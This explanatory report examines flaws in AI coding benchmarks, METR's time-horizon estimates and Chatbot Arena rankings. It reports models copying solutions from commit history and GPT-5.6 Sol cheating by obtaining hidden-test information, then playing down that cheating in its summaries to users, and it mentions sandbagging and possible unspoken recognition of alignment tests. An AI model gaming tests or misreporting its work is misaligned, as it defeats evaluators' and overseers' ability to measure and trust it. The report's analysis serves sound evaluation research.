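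The drop of 5.2 points, or 26 problems, is only a rough measure of the copying, because the model might have solved some of the copied problems unaided and scores vary between runs. The corrected figure is also uncertain. Yang and colleagues list identical scores for two variants of the model on SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks, although the variants differ by 21 points on a fourth, so one row may contain a transcription error.

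Testers can easily close such leaks once they know about them. Epoch AI deletes all Git history after the date of the issue and blocks network access during the run. Neither measure helps if the model learned the answer in training.

### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it advised other developers to report scores on SWE-bench Pro instead. The data company Scale AI had launched that benchmark in September 2025, and its *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) advertises it as harder and "contamination-resistant". OpenAI conceded that the benchmark was imperfect, but it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

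*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an objection posted the next day on the forum LessWrong, describes using Claude to audit 100 randomly chosen tasks and finding that the tests were often too lenient. One task requires that users be able to register with an invitation but no email address, yet both of its tests supply an email address. In another task, the project's developers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the benchmark copied the tests that went with the mistake, so a model that implements the operator correctly fails.

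In July 2026, OpenAI published its own audit of SWE-bench Pro. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of these tasks are broken, and OpenAI retracted its recommendation of the benchmark.

An automated filter first read the tasks, the tests and earlier attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks. Two reviews of the flagged tasks followed. In one, AI agents examined the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers looked at each task. The two audits are easy to confuse, because their percentages refer to different groups of tasks:

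| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 flagged by a filter |
| Judged faulty | 82 | 200 (agents and researcher) or 249 (engineers) |
| Share of reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 70% or 87% |
| Share of the whole set | at least 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

OpenAI sorted the faults in SWE-bench Pro into four kinds: overly strict tests, descriptions that omit requirements, lenient tests, and descriptions that point to the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description specifies one space and the hidden test requires two.

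If the audit is right, the best-scoring model must have passed some broken tasks. Its score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model passed at least 56 broken ones. The agent review attributed about 30 of the broken tasks to lenient tests. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 26 tasks that should have been hard to pass honestly. It may have guessed the missing details, or it may have remembered the fixes or found them. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June because some models were copying solutions from the commit history.

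### What automated audits detect and miss

Reviews by five or six engineers per task are expensive, so researchers have tried to automate part of the work. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one such tool, BenchGuard, which uses a language model to look for contradictions among a task's instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment settings. In one task from ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis, the instruction names one data file and the reference solution reads another. The benchmark's creators confirmed 12 defects that BenchGuard had found and several rounds of human review had missed.

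That result doesn't show how many defects the tool missed, so Tu and colleagues also used 50 bioinformatics tasks in which experts had identified 24 separate problems. The best single model found 13 of them (54.2%), and five models together found 20 (83.3%) for less than $15. The five models produced 383 findings in total, many overlapping or minor, so an expert still has to sort them. The expert corrections came from Phylo, a company where several of the researchers work, though they say the experts worked independently of BenchGuard.

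Comparing the instruction with the tests would expose the missing function name in the pylint task. However, Tu and colleagues have not yet tried BenchGuard on tasks like those in SWE-bench, where a model repairs a whole project. BenchGuard's list of environment defects covers missing software, wrong file paths and insufficient resources, but not an answer left where the model can find it. It also can't detect contamination, because it examines the task and not what a model learned in training.

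The other approach ignores the content of the questions and looks at which models got them right. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the assumption that a benchmark measures a single ability. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is then

p = σ(θ − z),

where θ is the model's ability, z is the question's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. It follows that models with higher total scores should do better on every question. If strong models fail a question that weak ones pass, the question may be faulty. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes one such fault, where the correct answer was "$5" and the grader rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00".

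Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions the method flagged were flawed. Such flaws can change how models rank. After other researchers corrected GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place. But Truong and colleagues found that none of their statistics caught every invalid question, and the statistics can also flag a valid question that needs a different skill from the others.

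A more serious weakness for a benchmark like SWE-bench is that the method can't flag an impossible task. If every model fails a task, its results don't vary, so there is no correlation to calculate. Contamination can also hide faults, because if the strongest models have memorized the most fixes, they will pass a faulty task that weaker models fail, and a good task produces the same pattern.

The data for such an audit already exist. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* page has the results of 134 systems on all 500 problems. A model that assumes a single underlying ability, fitted to 80% of these results, predicts the rest with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That assumption is therefore reasonable here, but the model would fit just as well if part of the "ability" were familiarity with the answers.

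### Decisions that cited a withdrawn score

OpenAI acknowledges that benchmark results inform its deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework. It doesn't name any decision that relied on SWE-bench Verified or SWE-bench Pro, or say whether it reconsidered one, so outsiders can't tell whether withdrawing the benchmarks changed anything except future reports.

Some faults in SWE-bench Pro lower scores and others raise them, so nobody can correct an old score by adding or subtracting 30 points. Anyone who relied on an old score would need to regrade the stored runs on the sound tasks or decide how much the score had mattered.

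The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, also uses the benchmark on a public dashboard of AI progress. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how CAIS checked its setup by reproducing OpenAI's published figures for GPT-5.4. This is a good check for harness errors, but it can't reveal broken tasks, because CAIS and OpenAI used the same ones.

The choice of benchmark can change which coding agent a firm buys. The Decoder reports that when Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE, its overall score for OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76. This put Codex ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

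### OpenAI as auditor and competitor

OpenAI therefore stood to gain from the retirement of SWE-bench Pro. In the index, Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on that benchmark and between 64 and 84 on the others. OpenAI had a similar interest in the retirement of SWE-bench Verified, since METR notes that Anthropic's models had held the top score for most of that benchmark's history. OpenAI also designed both audits, and the agents that reviewed SWE-bench Pro ran on its own Codex.

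On the other hand, OpenAI was criticising a benchmark it had created and then one it had recommended, and it reported contamination in its own model. Its example tasks are public, so anyone can check that the pylint tests import a function the issue never mentions. Outsiders had found similar faults in SWE-bench Pro months earlier. A commenter on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited the whole set and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's two reviews flagged about 23% and 25% of tasks, excluding those marked mainly for lenient tests, which is close to the top of that range.

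The faults are real, though their exact rates depend on OpenAI's reviewers. OpenAI's choice of which benchmarks to audit is harder to check. A company could report accurately on every benchmark it audits and still bias comparisons in its favor by auditing only those on which it trails. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but a buyer comparing its models with a competitor's should want someone else to audit the benchmarks on which OpenAI leads.

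## How analysis choices and cheating changed METR's time-horizon estimates

METR is a non-profit that doesn't sell AI models, so it has no product to favour. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. To calculate one, METR must decide how to fit a curve to the results and how to score runs in which the model cheated. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored those runs.

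### From passes and failures to hours

METR introduced the time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model works on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete.

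METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. These people know as little about a task's background as a new hire would, so someone familiar with the code might need much less time. The current version of the test, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. METR puts 31 of them at eight hours or more, but measured human times for only 5 of those and used estimates for the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours.

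METR runs each model several times on every task, and describes the chance of success with the formula

p = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here p is the probability that the model completes the task, t is the time a human needs for it, and h is the model's 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped function that Truong and colleagues also used, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, so p is σ(0), or 50%.

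For each model, METR looks for the h and β that make the observed results most likely. In practice, it maximises

L = Σ w [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)],

where the sum covers all tasks and S is the share of runs on a task that the model passed. The weight w is 1/√n for a task that belongs to a family of n similar tasks, which stops large families from dominating the result. To get a confidence interval, METR repeats the fit many times on random resamples of the families, tasks and runs.

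The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

A model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours has an 80% horizon of 2 hours if its slope is 1 (8 × 1/4), but only 30 minutes if its slope is 0.5 (8 × (1/4)²). That difference would matter to a buyer who needs reliable work, but the 80% figure is not measured separately. A METR researcher who co-wrote the original paper warns that, because two parameters have to describe the whole curve, a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

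### The mistaken penalty term

Until March 3, 2026, METR's software maximised 10L − β² instead of L. Subtracting a term like β² is called regularisation, and statisticians often do it to keep a parameter from taking an extreme value when data are scarce. In this case, there was no good reason to pull the slope towards zero, and METR describes the term as a mistake. Steeper curves have a larger β, so the term penalised them more and the software chose curves that were slightly too flat.

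A flatter curve raises a strong model's 50% horizon because most of the evidence about such a model comes from tasks it usually passes. Suppose a model passes 80% of two-hour tasks, and the test has few tasks long enough to show where its success rate drops to 50%. A curve through that two-hour point reaches 50% at 8 hours if its slope is 1, and at about 9.3 hours if its slope is 0.9. Removing the penalty in this example would cut the horizon by 14%.

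The effect is reversed for a weak model, because most of the evidence comes from tasks it usually fails. The flatter curve reaches 50% at a shorter task length, so the penalty lowered the horizon. The mistake raised the estimates for the newest models and lowered them for the oldest, which made progress look slightly faster than it was.

METR corrected the software by changing a value from 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

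That change is modest compared with the confidence intervals. In January, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. But a known bias still matters, because anyone comparing two strong models, or a new model with an old one, uses the central estimates.

### How far reasonable choices move one model

After finding the mistake, a METR researcher checked how much other choices in the analysis affected the results. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive to these choices, because the model had the longest time horizon at that point and few tasks were hard enough to show its limits.

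| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected model, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 h |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, a model with better results oddly gets a lower score. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, on which the formula predicts almost certain success. Failing one task in ten where the curve predicts one failure in a thousand reduces L so much that the software fits a flatter curve, which gives those failures a higher probability. The flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without the easy failures, the curve is steeper, and the 50% horizon drops by a quarter while the 80% horizon almost doubles.

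About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model could have seen their solutions in training. Leaving these tasks out changes the 50% horizon by 5–10% for most models, but lowers it by 40% for Opus 4.6. Almost all of that drop comes from a few tasks in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Opus 4.6 passed every run of one task that Opus 4.5 had failed every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar tasks, so the improvement may be real, but a few tasks still account for almost five hours of the estimate.

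The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of staff estimates within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower their 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR thinks the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

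Most of these alternatives stay within the published confidence interval, and METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of formula. Still, all the alternatives in the table lower the estimate for Opus 4.6. The original 12 hours was defensible but at the high end of what the same runs could support. A shared slope also predicted results on unseen task families better than METR's own formula did.

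### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, before the model's general release. It reported that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same simple scaffold. METR counts as cheating both exploiting flaws in the test and using any strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, for example, Sol obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer.

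METR flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change a run's score. Its standard rule counts cheating as failure. For Sol, it also published the results under two other rules:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
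| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

A model might attempt a 20-hour task six times, cheat in four runs, and pass one of the two honest runs. Its success rate would be 17% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 50% if the tester discards the cheating runs, and 83% if the tester counts cheating as success. If the model cheats in all six runs, its success rate is 0% when cheating counts as failure and 100% when it counts as success, while discarding the runs leaves no data for this task.

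The last case explains the very wide interval in the middle row. A strong model passes nearly all the short tasks, so they provide little information about where its success rate falls to 50%. Estimating that point depends on the long tasks, and discarding the cheating runs left METR with no results for several of them. Without those results, the data barely limit how far the curve can extend beyond the longest task. The interval's upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

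Discarding cheating runs can also bias the estimate. If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs are the ones that were going well. METR did not report whether Sol did this, but testers who discard its cheating runs are assuming that it didn't.

Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. The rule still makes sense for a buyer, who has no use for a program that only appears to work. But it is the least cautious of the three rules for a developer checking for dangerous abilities, because it gives the lowest estimate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers a similar problem, sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. It says that testers should either overcome the sandbagging or use a conservative upper bound, but it has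 no corresponding rule for cheating.

Under all three rules, cheating that reviewers miss counts as success. METR could read Sol's raw chain of thought, the written reasoning the model produces before it acts, which probably helped reviewers spot cheating. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Sol often called a strategy cheating in its reasoning but played this down or left it out in its summaries for the user.

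How often a model cheats also depends on the test. METR believes that scaffold prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect the rate. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples, compared with 15% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Sol's record at METR is therefore not evidence that it cheats more than other models on every test.

METR had already seen a milder case in April, with GPT-5.4. According to an AI-generated news article by Smith, METR's preliminary estimate was about 13 hours if cheating was allowed and 5.7 hours if it counted as failure. The article wrongly describes the horizon as the time a model can work unaided, so its figures call for some caution. If they are right, the scoring rule changed GPT-5.4's result by a factor of about 2.3, compared with at least 24 for Sol.

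METR's policy is to publish a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it considers reliable. This keeps unreliable estimates off its chart. But if more models start to cheat as often as Sol, the models missing from the chart will mostly be ones that cheat, and the remaining ones could mislead readers about the trend.

### From no robust figure to a verdict

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement, but it still judged that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines that threshold as fully automated AI research, indicated by either of two developments. One is an AI agent that does research better than the best human scientists. The other is OpenAI producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it needed in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. If a model reached this threshold,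 OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

METR judged that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and therefore that Sol could not completely automate AI research. It based this judgement on scores from other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

In its July 9 system card, OpenAI made the stronger claim that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached even the High threshold for self-improvement, although it classed all three as High in cybersecurity and biology. A model reaches High for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. METR's published summary includes no verdict on that threshold, so the claim rests mainly on OpenAI's own tests.

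OpenAI had just replaced many of those tests. Models were scoring close to the maximum on one older benchmark, and another turned out to contain problems that no model could solve under the test conditions. One new test uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Sol did better than GPT-5.5 but solved only some of the difficult bugs. In another new test, models had five hours to improve a small open model and often relied on a narrow set of strategies.

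The system card summarises METR's evaluation in one paragraph. It mentions the unusually high rate of cheating and METR's view that the horizon was not robust, but leaves out all three estimates and METR's caveat about oversight. It links to the full evaluation, but someone who reads only the system card won't learn that the estimates differed by a factor of more than 20.

### What METR could see and publish

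OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model, along with a version that METR calls "railfree", which presumably has fewer safeguards. It also provided the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up its Codex scaffold and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. METR did not get the deep access to internal systems that it says it needs to check whether training is making models better at evading OpenAI's monitoring.

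METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post. METR said there was an informal understanding that the review would cover only confidential information, and that it did not change any conclusion because of the review. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

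The caveat matters more here than it would if the time-horizon estimate had worked. METR is free to publish results that rest only on public information. But its verdict on Sol relied partly on scores supplied by OpenAI, and OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing an unfavourable verdict based on any that were not yet public. There is no sign that OpenAI blocked or changed anything. Still, under these terms, an unfavourable verdict might have been less likely to reach readers than a favourable one.

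METR attached the same note to an earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another OpenAI model. Anthropic's terms have varied. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement with 10 business days of access. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The evaluation was not meant to check whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

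METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came with better terms for readers. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose the removals and say whether a finding depended on them. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers. Outsiders know which conclusions depend on that evidence but can't check it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR admitted the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

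### Was the verdict on Sol justified?

The first argument for METR's verdict is that the Critical threshold is high. Even a reliable horizon of 71 hours would not show that a model can do research better than the best scientists. METR's tasks are self-contained, and software can score them. Research also involves choosing problems and judging unclear results.

Evidence from later in the year supports METR. In November, it released a new version of its test with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that one task asked models to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. If public models still failed at this in November, Sol is unlikely to have been a superhuman researcher in June.

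OpenAI's records of its own work also suggest that agents have not automated research. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says that OpenAI's agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours unaided in March and 46% by autumn. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The growth is uncertain because staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, but even in autumn the agents needed help with most of the longer tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's horizons considerably overstate what models can do in real research.

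The second indicator of Critical is that OpenAI is improving its models five times as fast as it did in 2024. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Although this estimate is for a different company and uses a different baseline, a fivefold acceleration at OpenAI several months earlier would be surprising.

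However, most of this evidence did not exist in June, and METR's stated reasons were weaker. The long-term trend is a poor guide to whether a particular model has departed from it. Developers run dangerous-capability tests partly to catch sudden jumps, which a tester who assumes the trend has continued would miss. METR had also produced much of the evidence for that trend with the same test that had just failed to measure Sol.

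OpenAI's scores are better evidence because they concern Sol itself, but they are the supplier's own figures, and an outside evaluation is valuable mainly because it doesn't depend on those. The blogger thezvi also concluded in *GPT-5.6* that Sol was a substantial improvement on GPT-5.5 but weaker than Anthropic's Mythos. His conclusion agrees with METR's view but is hardly independent support, because he was reading OpenAI's system card.

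Sol showed some evidence of growing research ability. The Decoder reports that it beat GPT-5.5 by 16 points on OpenAI's self-improvement suite, and that an OpenAI researcher used a fairly vague prompt to have it run the later training of Luna, a smaller model in the same family. Another OpenAI researcher said that a team of senior staff might previously have done this work. However, Sol's instructions were to find the right settings, choose suitable chips, start the training script and check that it was running, which is useful engineering but a much smaller achievement than inventing a better training method.

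METR also argued that Sol's open misbehaviour was partly reassuring, because OpenAI noticed and reported the cheating, which suggests that it would also notice something worse, such as a model secretly seeking power. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* questions this. In tests by Apollo Research, a group that looks for deceptive behaviour, Sol mentioned that it might be undergoing an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have recognised tests less often, or it may have recognised them without saying so. Catching clumsy cheating doesn't show that OpenAI would catch misbehaviour that is better hidden, and METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehave less visibly.

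METR was probably right that Sol was below Critical, because that threshold is so far above anything the other evidence suggested. But the verdict was an expert judgement based largely on the developer's information, and the time-horizon test contributed little to it. The verdict gives much less support to OpenAI's claim that Sol was also below High, because Sol was closer to that threshold.

*Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a LessWrong post, argues that the Critical threshold comes too late and that its indicators are not measurable. It proposes halting development when an independent body judges that METR's 50% horizon has passed two months. METR counts a month as 167 working hours, so the limit would be 334 hours. Sol's 11.3 hours is far below that, but counting cheating as success could bring it close to the limit or past it, so the rule would have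 to specify how to score cheating. The test would also need much longer tasks, since none in Time Horizon 1.1 takes more than 30 hours. METR's November update adds longer ones, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

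## Private test entries on Chatbot Arena before the release of Llama 4

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes, a developer can test many versions of a model in private and publish the score of only one. Readers then can't see how much the scores varied, as they could when METR published all three of its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta made 27 private entries in the months before it released Llama 4, a family of open models. The version of Llama 4 that then reached second place was not the one Meta offered for download.

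### How votes become ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site calls each comparison a battle. University researchers launched the site in 2023, and the organisation that runs it has since renamed itself from LMArena to Arena.

A model's share of wins depends partly on which opponents it happened to meet. To allow for this, the site uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank players from the results of paired contests. Each model i has a strength β_i, and the chance that it beats model j is

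P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i)).

The software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely, then turns each one into a rating, R = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) β. With ratings in place of strengths, the formula becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400)).

Suppose model A has a rating of 1300 and model B has 1200. A's chance of winning a battle against B is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%. Conversely, if A wins 640 of 1,000 battles against B, the formula puts A 100 points ahead. A lead of 20 points means A wins only 53% of the time.

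Every rating contains chance error because it rests on a limited number of votes. Singh and colleagues give the standard error as about 347/√n points for a model that plays n battles against equally strong opponents. That is 10 points after 1,200 battles and 6.3 after 3,000.

### The best of 27 equal entries

Suppose a developer enters 27 variants, each with a true rating of 1300 and a standard error of 10 points. Any one variant has about a 2.3% chance of scoring above 1320 by luck. The chance that at least one of the 27 scores above 1320 is 1 − 0.977^27, or almost half.

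The highest of 27 independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. The best variant will score about 1320 on average, so a developer that publishes only this score gains 20 points without improving anything. The gain grows slowly with the number of entries, averaging about 6 points with two entries, 15 with ten and 22 with fifty. Singh and colleagues use the approximation σ√(2 ln N) for N entries with standard error σ, which is too high for so few entries and gives 26 points for 27. A developer can select among benchmarks in the same way, by publishing only those on which its model did well.

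This arithmetic assumes the variants' errors are independent. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, point out that variants of one model tend to fail the same questions, so 27 of them offer fewer than 27 separate chances of a lucky score. In their examples, 27 correlated variants need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. They mainly studied benchmarks with fixed questions, but Chatbot Arena users write a new prompt for most battles, so errors there are probably closer to independent.

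A user would hardly notice a 20-point difference, but it can move a model several places up a crowded leaderboard. Small gaps often mean little even without private test entries. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses fixed questions, and only three of the gaps passed an ordinary significance test.

### When the variants really differ

Developers normally test variants that differ in quality. Suppose the true ratings of the 27 variants have a mean of 1300 and a standard deviation of 20 points, and each measurement again has a standard error of 10. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or 22.4 points, and the highest averages about 1345.

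True differences between variants account for 400/500 of the variance in the measured ratings. On average, the chosen variant is therefore 36 points better than a typical one, and the other 9 points of that 45-point gain are luck. Its published score is more accurate than in the first example, although the developer gained more than twice as much by choosing among variants. More votes would reduce the luck towards zero but would not remove the real advantage.

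A reader who will use that exact variant and shares the voters' preferences can rely on the 36 points. They are misleading for a reader who will get a different variant. They are also misleading for comparing two developers' general ability, because a competitor that has an equally good set of variants but must guess which one to enter will score 36 points lower on average.

### What the researchers found

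Singh and colleagues combined about two million battles with leaderboard snapshots from January 2024 to April 2025, which covered 243 models from 42 developers. LMArena removes private entries from the data it publishes, so the researchers also collected 5,864 battles themselves between January and March 2025, in which they asked the models who they were. LMArena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so these questions should not have affected the ratings.

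"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributed 27 private entries to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and found none from university laboratories. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

The counts are approximate because models can be wrong about who made them. For example, several of LMArena's own experimental entries answered that they were ChatGPT. Seven of the 27 entries attributed to Meta rest on one to four answers each. But LMArena did not dispute the number in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It also confirmed helping Meta with private testing for Llama 4, according to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

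Singh and colleagues could not see the private entries' scores, so they estimated the benefit by simulation. With 20 variants of differing quality, the best scored about 50 points above the average. In a second simulation, a developer with a weaker set of models overtook a stronger competitor by entering several variants against the competitor's one. Both results depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants differed, and nobody outside Meta knows how much Meta's variants differed.

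They also ran two live experiments in March 2025. In the first, they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling LMArena that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is ordinary chance, but it was enough to put four other models between the two copies in the ranking.

The second experiment compared two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had looked like good candidates for release. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is a little over twice its standard error, so the versions probably did differ. But the researchers describe these scores as the extremes of what they obtained, so the typical benefit may be smaller.

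### Unequal sampling and access to data

Private entries also let a developer record the prompts that users send to its models. When Cohere went from one private variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

How often the site shows a model also matters. On their busiest days, one OpenAI model and one Google model each appeared in about 34% of the battles that the researchers collected, while the highest figure for Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%. These are maximums from samples of only 100 to 200 battles a day, so they have the same problem as the best score from many entries, because a developer with more models has more chances of an unusually high day. But that can't fully explain a tenfold difference.

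Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data over the site's history and Google received 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Old prompts can help a developer prepare for new ones because users repeat themselves. In the researchers' data, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

To measure how much such data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from Chatbot Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly. The extra data therefore seems to have taught the model to do well on this kind of test without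 making it better in general.

The study also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although LMArena's code listed only 47 as retired. Users' prompts change over time, so a retired model keeps a rating based on older and possibly easier prompts. Open models were more likely than proprietary ones to disappear this way.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, and most of these findings favour Cohere's commercial interests. They began the study after noticing that the site rarely showed one of Cohere's models. They disclose this background in the paper. The identical-copies experiment is the easiest part for others to repeat, while the share of battles and the number of private entries are harder to check without LMArena's raw data.

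### The Maverick that voters saw

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its Maverick model entered the Chatbot Arena ranking in second place. The ranked entry was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", but the model developers could download was Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct.

Meta had described the experimental variant as optimised for conversation. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta had also labelled the entry as experimental but not explained that the result did not apply to the freely available model. Chatbot Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised entries.

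LMArena nevertheless blamed Meta, saying it should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement reproduced by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the variant's battles, in which its answers were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). The downloadable version gave shorter, plainer answers, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

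LMArena then tested the downloadable version, and several older models beat it, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to AiNews. The two versions wrote visibly different answers, so most of the gap between their results probably came from tuning one of them to please voters. Luck in choosing among private entries is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Meta told The Verge, a technology news site, that it experiments with many variants and that this one was optimised for chat. It added that it was curious to see what developers would build with the open model. That explains why the variant existed, but not why Meta entered it under the Maverick name when developers would be using a different version.

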